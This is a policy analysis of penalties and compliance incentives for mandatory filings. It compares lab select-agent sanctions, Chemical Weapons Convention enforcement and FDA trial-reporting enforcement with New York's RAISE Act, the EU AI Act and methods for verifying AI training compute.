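Much like Kaplow and Shavell's violator, a company that has missed a filing deadline can file late and pay whatever the authority charges, or stay silent and hope to go undetected. If the late fee is higher than the expected penalty for silence, a company that merely forgot to file has a reason to deliberately stay silent.

A full amnesty sets the late fee at zero. This brings in as many late filers as any fee could, but it removes the reason to file on time if people expect another amnesty. The medical journals' amnesty of 2005 avoided this problem fairly well, because it covered only trials already under way and had a firm end date.

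The US Internal Revenue Service took a different approach to undeclared foreign bank accounts. In 2009, while the Swiss bank UBS was handing over the names of American clients, the agency let account holders come forward for a penalty of 20 per cent of their highest balance. The law allowed up to 50 per cent for each year of wilful non-reporting. The agency raised the rate to 25 per cent in 2011 and 27.5 per cent in 2012, so those who waited faced a higher penalty rate. By 2018 more than 56,000 taxpayers had used these programmes and paid $11.1 billion in tax, interest and penalties. The discounts were much smaller than 90 per cent, but the UBS disclosures had presumably convinced account holders that p was high.

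An amnesty should normally exclude people whom officials are already investigating. They will almost certainly be caught anyway, so letting them off for a small fee would give officials no new information. Syria's 20 amendments to its declaration under Assad likewise often revealed little, because they tended to admit things that inspectors had already found evidence of.

### Sanctions on laboratories

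American law makes it a crime to knowingly possess a select agent without the required registration, with a maximum of five years in prison. The maximum is ten years for people the law bars from any access, such as those under indictment for a serious crime. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added civil fines of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and the government has since raised both for inflation. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) can also suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration.

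Because the crime requires knowledge, a scientist who has inherited a forgotten vial of plague commits no offence until they realise what it is. They can then report it, or destroy it in a steam steriliser and tell nobody. Destroying it removes the danger but leaves officials with no record that the vial existed or of who else might have taken material from the same box. A government that wants to know about such finds has to make scientists at least as comfortable reporting them as secretly destroying them.

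Thomas Butler's case probably had the opposite effect. Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. During the FBI investigation, he signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew it. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 other counts. Most concerned money from research contracts, and three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He was sentenced to two years in prison. Prosecutors had reasons for each charge, but a colleague who found samples missing from an inventory could easily have concluded that keeping quiet was safer.

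The best-known civil penalty is the $1 million that Texas A&M University agreed to pay in February 2008 over its unreported infections and other violations. This was the maximum fine for two violations, at $500,000 each, though CDC inspectors had found many more. The suspension of the university's select agent work probably hurt more than the fine, since it stopped experiments that outside funders were paying for. Unlike a fixed fine, a suspension is also a heavier penalty for a university with a larger programme, which has more research to lose.

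The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) now rarely uses its strongest sanctions. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations, according to its annual figures. Two registered entities were on corrective action plans, one of them for the first time that year. The programme passed 14 security matters to the FBI for possible investigation and referred one entity to the agriculture department's enforcement branch. It referred nobody to the health department's inspector general, the office that had settled with Texas A&M.

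### Fines for companies and lost votes for states

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has no power to punish companies. It requires each member state to make the banned activities crimes under its own law, which the United States did in 1998. Under its law, anyone who makes or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life, or face the death penalty if someone dies. Penalties for reporting and inspection violations are much lower. Before adjustments for inflation, the maximum civil fine is $5,000 for failing to file a report and $25,000 a day for refusing an inspection. A knowing violation of either duty can also bring up to a year in prison.

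American companies file their declarations even though the $5,000 fine for not filing should hardly deter them on the arithmetic alone. If an ink factory that failed to declare its thiodiglycol had a 5 per cent chance of detection, its expected fine would be $250, less than a good lawyer charges for an hour. Some managers file because they fear the criminal penalty, and many large companies want to obey the law and employ people to make sure they do. Fines for not filing can work at quite low levels when the filer has nothing to hide.

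A $5,000 fine for failing to file a declaration does almost nothing to deter a weapons maker, who already risks life in prison and would attract inspectors by filing truthfully. The fine therefore mainly affects lazy or forgetful companies, and criminal law has to deter the dangerous ones.

The treaty's penalties for governments are weaker still. Members can restrict a state's rights within the OPCW, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or refer a particularly grave case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. In April 2021 they voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. This was the first time they had suspended any member's rights, and it came more than seven years after Syria's first incomplete declaration.

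Losing one vote out of 193 is a small penalty for keeping sarin. The OPCW already knew that the declaration was incomplete, so the probability of detection (p) was 100 per cent, but the condition for honest declaration was still not met because the penalty (F) was close to zero.

The Security Council could have imposed a larger penalty. In September 2013 it adopted Resolution 2118, which said it would impose binding measures if Syria did not comply. But any of the five permanent members can veto such measures, and Russia was Assad's ally. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have sanctioned people and companies linked to Syrian chemical attacks. Later that year Russia blocked the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW body that had been identifying who was responsible for the attacks. Referral to the Security Council is therefore a serious threat mainly to states without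 a permanent member to protect them.

The heaviest penalties came from outside the treaty. American and European governments imposed sanctions, and the United States launched missile strikes in 2017 and 2018. The strikes were responses to chemical attacks rather than false declarations, so Assad could reasonably have thought that hidden stocks were fairly safe as long as he did not use them.

The treaty is more lenient toward governments that come forward, as Kaplow and Shavell would recommend. Albania joined apparently without knowing it had chemical weapons. Officials then found about 16 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard, in a bunker, and the government declared it in 2003. Albania faced no penalty, and the United States paid for much of the destruction. Fining Albania for declaring late would have discouraged other governments from declaring old weapons they found.

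### What a lack of sanctions can mean

The number of sanctions depends on how many violations occur, what share of them officials discover, and what share of those they decide to punish. A year with no suspensions could mean that violations were rare, that officials missed most of them, or that they rarely punished the ones they found.

The Federal Select Agent Program judges that registered laboratories are compliant overall and that no incident in 2024 caused a significant risk to public health or agriculture. It is assessing its own work, but it has some evidence. Inspectors visit most laboratories often enough to notice gross violations. Laboratories also reported 273 possible releases in 2024, more than one per registered entity on average, and none caused illness, death or spread outside the laboratory. People would probably have reported fewer mishaps if they had expected severe punishment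 for each one.

Regulators may also have good reasons to keep severe sanctions in reserve. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an inspector should usually begin with persuasion and escalate only if the company resists. On that view, FSAP's corrective action plans work because laboratories remember what happened to Texas A&M, a deterrent effect that penalty statistics don't record.

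But outsiders, not inspectors, exposed both the Texas A&M infections and Dugway's live anthrax. This suggests that registered laboratories can commit serious violations for years without FSAP noticing. A low number of sanctions is also no evidence about unregistered holders, who have no registration for FSAP to suspend. Officials could test the favourable interpretation by inspecting a random sample of laboratories much more thoroughly than usual and counting the violations they had previously missed. If they found few, that interpretation would be more credible. The same uncertainty applies to the FDA's power to fine the sponsors of clinical trials.

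Syria's violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention were known and serious, but the treaty's members did not impose even a mild sanction until 2021.

### Penalties for AI developers

New York's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the caps were $10 million and $30 million until legislators cut them to bring the law closer to California's, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

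Anthropic is a convenient test case because it has just published its revenue, though nothing suggests it intends to avoid filing. The company reported revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026 in the amended prospectus for its share sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches that, revenue for 2026 will be about $50.2 billion.

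The break-even chance of detection is the cost of declaring divided by the penalty. Suppose declaring costs either $200,000 a year in lawyers and staff time, or $10 million because it would delay a release or reveal something valuable to competitors. Each penalty is the legal maximum.

| Penalty | Maximum | Break-even chance if declaring costs $200,000 | Break-even chance if declaring costs $10 million |
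|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 20% | None |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 6.7% | None |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 20% | None |
| EU, on Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | 0.15% | 7.3% |
| EU, on its estimated 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion | 0.013% | 0.7% |

"None" means that the fine is smaller than the cost of declaring, so a self-interested company would not declare even if it were certain to be caught. Under New York's original cap of $10 million, the figure in the first row would have been 2 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

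In the third quarter Anthropic took in about $7.7 million an hour, so New York's maximum fine for a first violation equaled roughly eight minutes of revenue. The European maximum rises with revenue, and Anthropic's could be about eleven times as high if based on 2026 revenue rather than 2025 revenue. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so a $1.5 billion fine would be a real burden, whereas a fine set as a percentage of profits would have been zero.

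The European figures somewhat overstate the law's deterrent effect, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement and is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a late form. If the fine were a hundredth of the maximum, or about $1.4 million based on 2025 revenue, the break-even chance for a $200,000 filing would be 15 per cent, close to New York's.

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, much as FSAP can suspend a laboratory. If a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had come from the EU, a month's withdrawal would have cost it about $1.1 billion in sales. New York's current Act has no similar penalty. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor that would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies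 use. Legislators could apply such a limit to developers that fail to register.

The low American caps on fines probably matter little for the best-known developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are widely known to train frontier models, so their chance of being caught if they didn't file is close to 100 per cent, and even a modest fine exceeds the cost of an ordinary filing. They would also not want to explain to investors or customers why they had refused to file. The caps matter more for a company that keeps a large model for its own use, because it is less likely to be caught, has more to lose by declaring and has no customers who could refuse to deal with it.

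### A developer that never registers in New York

The RAISE Act has a separate penalty for failing to register. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT may fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day and collect an amount equal to the assessments it owes, meaning its share of the office's running costs. The Paypers reports that the state may also take enforcement action against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson declined to say how.

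A full year of the daily fine comes to $365,000, which may be less than a company's assessment. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million to implement the Act. Nobody has published how many companies will share that cost or in what proportions, but if eight split it equally, each would pay $1.3 million.

Registration would then cost a developer $1.5 million in the first year: the $1.3 million share plus $200,000 for lawyers and staff. If DIGIT caught an unregistered developer at the end of the year, the developer would owe $365,000 in fines and $1.3 million in arrears, a total of $1.665 million. The break-even chance of detection is 1.5 / 1.665, or 90 per cent. The penalty is weak because most of it is money the developer should have paid anyway.

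The cost-sharing rule may help detection a little. If one of the eight companies did not register, the other seven would each pay about $186,000 more, so they would have some reason to report it to DIGIT.

The attorney general may be able to add the $1 million and $3 million penalties, but this is less clear. Under the New York State Senate's text, they apply when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. Filing a disclosure statement with an office arguably counts as transmitting a document. The registration section's fines also come on top of any other penalty under the Act. But the National Law Review treats the two as distinct provisions, and a developer's lawyers could argue that legislators who wrote a specific fine for failing to register did not intend a second one. If the larger penalty applies, the break-even chance falls from 90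 to 56 per cent for a first violation.

A secretive developer would probably also break other parts of the Act by not publishing a safety framework or submitting quarterly summaries of its risk assessments. DIGIT's guidance makes these summaries due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so those for the first three quarters of 2027 would normally fall due that year. If a court counted the missing framework as a first violation and the three missing summaries as later ones, the maximum penalty would be $1 million plus three times $3 million, or $10 million. The developer could reply that the Act requires a summary of "any assessment" and that it had made no assessment.

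The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies publish, according to Infobae. This should make it harder for companies to get away with a poor framework, but the centre's staff cannot review one that a company never published.

The Act also words the duty to register and the daily fine inconsistently. The duty applies to a large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a "frontier model", but the fine, in the New York State Senate's text of section 1428, applies to anyone who does so with a "large frontier model". The Act defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer, but not a large frontier model. A judge would probably read the phrase sensibly, though a company facing a long-running fine could afford to argue about it. The legislature could fix the inconsistency by deleting "large"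 from the penalty clause.

A developer that has missed the registration deadline may find it less expensive to stay silent than to come forward. Suppose it realises on 1 July 2027 that it should have registered on 1 January, and thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered if it says nothing. It owes $181,000 in daily fines and, on the earlier assumption, $650,000 in assessments for the half-year. The expected cost of silence is 20 per cent of $831,000, or about $166,000. Even if DIGIT waived all the daily fines, coming forward would cost $650,000.

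To follow Kaplow and Shavell, DIGIT would have to reduce the arrears too, which would be unfair to companies that paid on time. Spreading the arrears over several years might be an acceptable compromise. The Act says that the office "may" impose the fines, so it can probably waive them. It could also use its power to make rules to publish a policy on late registration. A policy announced before January would at least tell a company that missed the deadline by accident what it would have to pay.

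The attorney general may have a stronger option in section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that engages in repeated or persistent illegality. The RAISE Act forbids an unregistered large developer to operate a frontier model in the state and preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could argue that each day of unregistered operation is part of a persistent violation. An order to stop using the model in New York would cost most developers far more than $1,000 a day, but no court has yet decided whether the argument works. A developer could avoid both the order and the fines by keeping the model entirely out of New York, because the Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

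## How well clinical trial reporting is obeyed

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to fine anyone who fails to register an applicable clinical trial or report its results, but it has never fined anyone. American trial reporting therefore shows how many people obey filing requirements when the regulator can fine them but doesn't.

Outsiders can detect a missing report more easily than a missing registration. If the Ohio hospital never registers its antidepressant trial, nothing about the trial appears on ClinicalTrials.gov. If the hospital registers the trial but never reports the results, the entry shows an empty results section and the date when the researchers finished measuring the main outcome (the primary completion date). Anyone can add a year to that date and see that the results are late.

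Sponsors normally have a year to report results, but King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) lists several ways to extend the deadline. A sponsor can certify that the FDA has not yet approved the product, which delays the deadline by up to two years, or request more time for a reason such as a natural disaster. Outsiders who overlook these extensions will count some lawful trials as overdue.

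Figures on compliance with results reporting cover only researchers who registered their trials. These researchers are presumably more careful than those who didn't, so the figures probably overstate compliance among all researchers.

### From the first letter to the daily fine

The FDA starts with a Pre-Notice, a letter that describes the possible violation and asks the sponsor or lead investigator to correct it within 30 days. Staff then review the trial again. If they decide the recipient has broken the law, the FDA sends a Notice of Noncompliance, posts it online and passes it to the National Institutes of Health, according to AGG's *Open Up Your Eyes*. The recipient then has another 30 days to correct the violation before the FDA can impose daily fines.

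Under the 2007 law, the FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for all the violations in one case, plus up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues after those 30 days. Inflation adjustments had raised both limits to $14,724 by August 2024, and they are probably a little over $15,000 now. At the 2024 rate, a sponsor that stayed in violation for a year after the 30 days could owe about $5.4 million in daily fines, nearly 15 times what an unregistered AI developer could owe in daily fines in New York over the same period.

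The daily fine starts only after a Notice, which is the second letter a company receives. A company with embarrassing results can therefore miss the deadline, wait for the Notice, file within 30 days and, in practice, pay nothing.

A widely repeated estimate of more than $120 billion in uncollected fines is misleading, because the FDA had not sent the Notices it needed to charge most of that money. The figure appears in *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, which the Good Men Project reprinted from the magazine Undark. It comes from the FDAAA Trials Tracker, an Oxford University website that lists overdue results, and apparently counts every day a trial has been late.

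### Ten Notices and no fines

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight Notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page has a column for fines, which still showed none in July. In October the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). These letters appear to be formal Notices, which would bring the total to ten. An earlier FDA letter to Duchesnay concerned a trial of Diclegis, a morning sickness drug, in pregnant adolescents.

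The agency moves slowly between the two letters. The dates are available for seven of the first eight Notices.

| Recipient | Pre-Notice | Notice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 months |
| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 months |
| An individual doctor | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 months |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 months |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 months |
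| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 months |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 months |

The letters also go almost entirely to people who have registered. The FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* page listed about 170 letters by October 2024, and only two had no registry number beside the recipient's name. All of the first eight Notices had a registry number. The FDA can find some unregistered trials because companies that apply to test or sell a drug must certify that they have followed the registration rules, but this check misses trials that require no such application.

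### How many trials report their results

In 2012, Andrew Prayle and colleagues published one of the first counts of compliance. Of 738 trials that finished in 2009 and were legally required to report results, 22 per cent had done so within a year of finishing. Of another 727 trials that the law covered but did not yet require to report, generally because the FDA had not approved the product, 10 per cent had reported. The groups differed in other ways, but the gap of 12 percentage points is a rough measure of the requirement's effect before the FDA had enforced it.

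In a much larger study published in 2015, Monique Anderson and colleagues used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that the law probably covered and that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Only 13.4 per cent reported results within a year, and 38.3 per cent had reported by September 2013. The one-year rate was 17 per cent for industry trials, 8 per cent for trials with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 6 per cent for those with other government or academic funding.

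Anderson's team then checked 205 of the trials by hand and found that many of the companies had a lawful reason to delay. Allowing for these delays, they estimated that about 80 per cent of industry trials had complied within five years, compared with about half of the NIH-funded ones. The headline figure of 13.4 per cent therefore overstates how many sponsors broke the law.

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, who built the Oxford tracker, published the next major count in 2020. By then the 2016 regulation had made it clearer who had to report. They left out trials with a permitted delay and found 4,209 whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9 per cent of these trials, and on time or late for 63.8 per cent. Large sponsors did far better than those with only a few trials, probably because they employ people to watch the deadlines.

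In 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 per cent of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the law and were past their reporting deadline had no results on the registry. King & Spalding point out that the agency did not say what period it had analysed.

| Count | Trials | Reported within the deadline | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle, 2012 | 738 | 22% | Not measured |
| Anderson, 2015 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
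| DeVito, 2020 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | Not published | Not published | 70.4% |

Reporting has clearly improved since the early years, but the last column may overstate recent progress, because the share of due trials with results can rise even if sponsors' behaviour doesn't change. Suppose that every year 1,000 trials fall due, 650 report within a year of the deadline, another 100 report the year after, and the rest never do. When the first group is one year past its deadline, 65 per cent of due trials have results. A year later there are two groups, and the share is (750 + 650) / 2,000, or 70 per cent. The year after that it is about 72 per cent.

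The share of trials that report on time does not have this problem, and it seems to have changed little. DeVito and colleagues found no improvement between July 2018 and September 2019. In 2021 DeVito told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that fewer than 40 per cent of covered trials were meeting the one-year deadline. Late reporting is also common for drugs that reach the market. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results from 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took more than a year to appear on average, though some of those sponsors will have had lawful extensions.

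### Letters and e-mails

Nearly everyone who does get a Pre-Notice complies. In *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024) reported that over 90 per cent of recipients complied after the first 57 letters. According to RAPS, Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues found that recipients took a median of 22 days after the letter to submit the missing information. Acceleron, the first company to receive a Notice, had ignored the FDA's earlier letter but filed its negative results within a day of the Notice.

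The letters very probably prompted the responses, since the trials were months or years overdue and half the recipients responded within about three weeks. However, there was no control group, and a few of these sponsors would have filed anyway. Curtin's group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, campaigns for more enforcement, so it has an interest in finding that enforcement works. The FDA also benefits from the figures, which it uses to argue that it does not need fines.

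However, each Pre-Notice takes a lot of staff time. The FDA sent about 60 between October 2024 and April 2026, or roughly 40 a year. At that rate, if each letter covered one trial, the FDA would need 75 years to send letters for 3,000 overdue trials.

On 30 March 2026 the agency sent automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not finished the registry's quality checks. The messages were requests for voluntary compliance, not formal Pre-Notices.

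A randomised experiment that Annabel Maruani and colleagues published in 2014 is the best guide to what such messages might achieve. They e-mailed reminders about 190 of 379 trials with overdue results. Six months later, 24 per cent of the trials in the e-mail group had results on the registry, compared with 14 per cent of the others. If the FDA's messages had the same effect, they would have produced about 300 extra sets of results and reduced the share of trials without results from 29.6 to roughly 27 per cent.

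Trial sponsors should be more likely to act on an e-mail from the FDA than on one from French academics, so the real effect may be larger. Till Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED, also expected hundreds of new results. The FDA does not appear to have published a count of the responses, although it could get one by searching its own registry for the same 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the messages, had left the post by June, according to the National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). The agency has not said whether it will send such messages again.

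### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a Notice. The agency refused to commit to either and explained its reasons at length in its reply (FDA, 2024).

Its first reason was that no software can reliably tell which trials the law covers. Staff have to read confidential applications to find out, and the same people handle inspections of clinical research, which the FDA considers more important to public health. A fine would take much more work, because the FDA would have to gather evidence, find witnesses and prove the violation to an administrative law judge. The sponsor could then appeal twice, the second time to a federal court. By December 2023, recipients had resolved all five Notices without such proceedings.

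The FDA also reported that it had inspected more than 430 sponsors and investigators since 2017 and found few violations of the registry rules. This is hard to reconcile with the 29.6 per cent it announced two years later. The inspections probably found few violations because the FDA tends to inspect sponsors who are seeking approval for a product, and they have good reason to keep their paperwork in order. The results are therefore weak evidence of compliance among other investigators, such as a university doctor who has moved to another hospital and forgotten a small trial.

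Jennifer Miller, a bioethicist at Yale, told Undark that there was "rampant disregard" for the law. She wants the FDA to impose the daily fine on sponsors that still refuse to report. DeVito is less interested in fines. He thinks simply telling sponsors they are late could bring in many results, but he worries that the March messages were a one-off and finds the FDA's choice of targets opaque. Curtin and colleagues noticed that one of the few Notices concerned a treatment for rosacea, a skin condition, which is an odd choice given that the FDA says it concentrates on the greatest risks.

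The two sides also disagree about why results are missing. Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who advise sponsors, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and companies that no longer exist. Two other lawyers told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that many people do not know about the requirement or forget it. Lawyers for sponsors have a reason to say this, but the low academic reporting rates support them, since universities have no share price to protect. The quick replies to Pre-Notices do not show which explanation is right, because a forgetful researcher and a company that had planned to wait for a letter would both file soon after getting one.

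The FDA's argument about cost is reasonable for most of these cases, but it explains less well why the agency has never fined anyone in 19 years. A single contested case would be expensive, but other sponsors would learn that waiting carries a risk. The legal obstacles may also have grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud without a jury trial. Some lawyers think the ruling could limit the FDA's fines too.

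### Public trackers, Parliament and funders

The Oxford tracker, which names every sponsor with overdue results, went online in February 2018. The FDA sent almost no letters during the tracker's first two years, so that period is a useful test of publicity alone. The tracker's creators found that compliance stayed flat. Publicity may have prevented a decline, but it did not produce the improvement they had hoped for.

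Britain had better results with a similar tracker. In 2018 Goldacre and colleagues examined 7,274 trials on the European register whose results were due. About half had reported. The rate was 68 per cent for trials run by companies, but only 11 per cent for those run by universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. They put each sponsor's record online that September. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was already investigating, and in January 2019 its chair, Norman Lamb, wrote to universities and hospital trusts demanding that they improve and warning that they could be questioned in Parliament if they did not.

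Reporting by British universities then rose steeply. It is hard to know how much of the rise was due to Parliament, because Europe's drug regulator was also e-mailing reminders, though it had no legal power to enforce them. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* attributes a substantial rise in reporting across Europe to those reminders, and notes that the gains were largest where national regulators had also sent their own. But universities in France, Italy and Spain were on the same tracker and remained well behind the British ones. The most plausible explanation is that the tracker mattered more in Britain because a university's leaders could expect a committee of MPs to read it.

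Reporting in France is still poor. Only 21 per cent of public-sector trials completed there in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 69 per cent of private-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). European law allows fines for failing to report results, but they are rare. After a critical government report, the Paris public hospitals promised to publish all their missing results by 2028.

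Funders have more influence over academics than trackers or fines do, if they use it. The US health department's inspector general checked 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had reported 35 on time, 12 late and 25 not at all, and NIH had kept funding researchers who had not reported. Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme, by contrast, withholds part of a grant until it receives the final report, and well over 90 per cent of its projects have been published. The programme also runs its own journal, so its researchers do not need to find another journal willing to publish their results, which must explain some of the difference.

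### Overdue AI filings

Reminders should work well for AI developers that have registered. In New York, DIGIT will know who they are and when each filing is due. If eight developers register, DIGIT would receive at most 32 quarterly risk summaries a year, so its staff could call every developer that files late. DIGIT would also have little of the FDA's difficulty in working out which of thousands of trials the law covers.

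But DIGIT may not be able to tell when a summary is missing, because a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. DIGIT could solve this by requiring every large developer to file each quarter, even if only to state that it had nothing to report, because any developer that didn't file would then be late.

For publicity to work, New York would also need to change its public list of registered developers, which will not show whether they are up to date with their other filings. DIGIT could add the due date of each filing and whether it had arrived, without releasing the contents. Journalists and researchers could then track compliance, as Goldacre's group does for clinical trials, and legislators could call in developers with overdue filings. The list would not need to cover the transparency reports due when a developer deploys a new model, because the launch is public and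 anyone can look for the report.

DIGIT should also avoid letting developers delay without being fined, as trial sponsors can. Its daily fine for not registering appears to cover the days before DIGIT sends a notice, which is better than the FDA's rule. It could waive the fine for developers that file late without prompting and fine those that file only after a letter.

None of this would reach a developer that had never registered.

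## How far the precedents fit AI models

Chemical and pathogen inspectors look for physical things in buildings. A trained AI model is a file, so its owner can send it abroad without shipping anything. Some critics conclude from this and other differences that the older regimes are a poor guide to AI.

### Copying and moving a model

A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 11 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so a mass balance like the OPCW's would show nothing missing. Ansari notes that frontier models can reach terabytes in size, which may make theft somewhat easier to notice. This does not help officials if the company itself is hiding the model.

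Pathogens can also multiply without leaving a gap in the inventory, but the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) checks who has access and approves every transfer. New York's registration duty includes neither control. A thief who copies a model has not trained anything, so a duty based on training compute would probably not apply to the thief.

But training the first copy is expensive and hard to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that advanced AI chips are the easiest of developers' resources to account for, because they are specialised and bulky. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has many other uses. A registry that applies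 at training therefore covers a model when it is most visible, though it provides little information about where the copies go afterwards.

Developers may not always need one large building to train a model. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of New York's threshold. Ansari thinks large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if the method keeps scaling.

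### Measuring training compute

A chemist can identify sarin in a sample from any factory, but nobody can determine a model's training compute by examining the finished model. The file shows the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. A 400-billion-parameter model falls below New York's threshold if its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens and above it on 42 trillion, but the file is the same size either way. An inspector would need training logs or some other record to tell the two cases apart. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figures developers reported.

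The contrast with chemicals is smaller in practice, because OPCW inspectors rarely take samples at factories. However, a factory manager who falsifies a batch log knows that a sample could contradict it, and AI developers do not yet face a comparable risk.

Researchers are developing a method called proof-of-learning to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between one save and the next. An inspector then picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training and checks whether it produces the saved weights. If a developer had faked 50 of 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeated 20, the chance of picking at least one fake would be about 65 per cent. The inspector would still have to recognise it, and Ansari warns that current versions of the method are not provably secure.

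Chips could also count their own arithmetic operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but they were built for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, a total of at least five and a half years.

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses. These checks correspond to correctness and completeness. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do both: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

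The technical methods still need substantial research. Governments could use whistleblowers and interviews much sooner, although Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates human sources as highly feasible within a year.

A sensible violator would choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false figure for a declared training run but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the violator would hide the data centre, and better tests of declared models would not make that any easier to detect.

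*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests testing whether declarations are complete by matching every publicly available model to a training run that inspectors have verified. If every model has a match, a large secret run becomes less likely. The proposal depends on special security hardware around the chips, which Ansari says still needs research and development. It would miss any model a company kept for its own use.

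### A short list of developers

Officials can already name most of the companies that train frontier models. New York's register will probably be far shorter than the list of thousands of industrial sites declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a missing company should be easier to notice.

The number of large data centres is also manageable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts, but describes it as a likely undercount because it omits some corporate and Chinese facilities. Developers have built many more since 2023. Even so, an agency could plausibly inspect every one over a few years, which the OPCW cannot do with chemical plants at its current rate.

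This advantage will shrink as training takes less compute and power. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The power needed would then fall by a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 a year. A capability that needs a 56-megawatt cluster today would need about 12 megawatts next year and 2.4 the year after. By then many more companies could afford the training run, and the cluster would fit in a fairly ordinary data centre.

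If legislators lowered the compute threshold to include those later developers, the list would grow and become harder to complete. Baker and colleagues accept that no one can control a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the newest capabilities long enough to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

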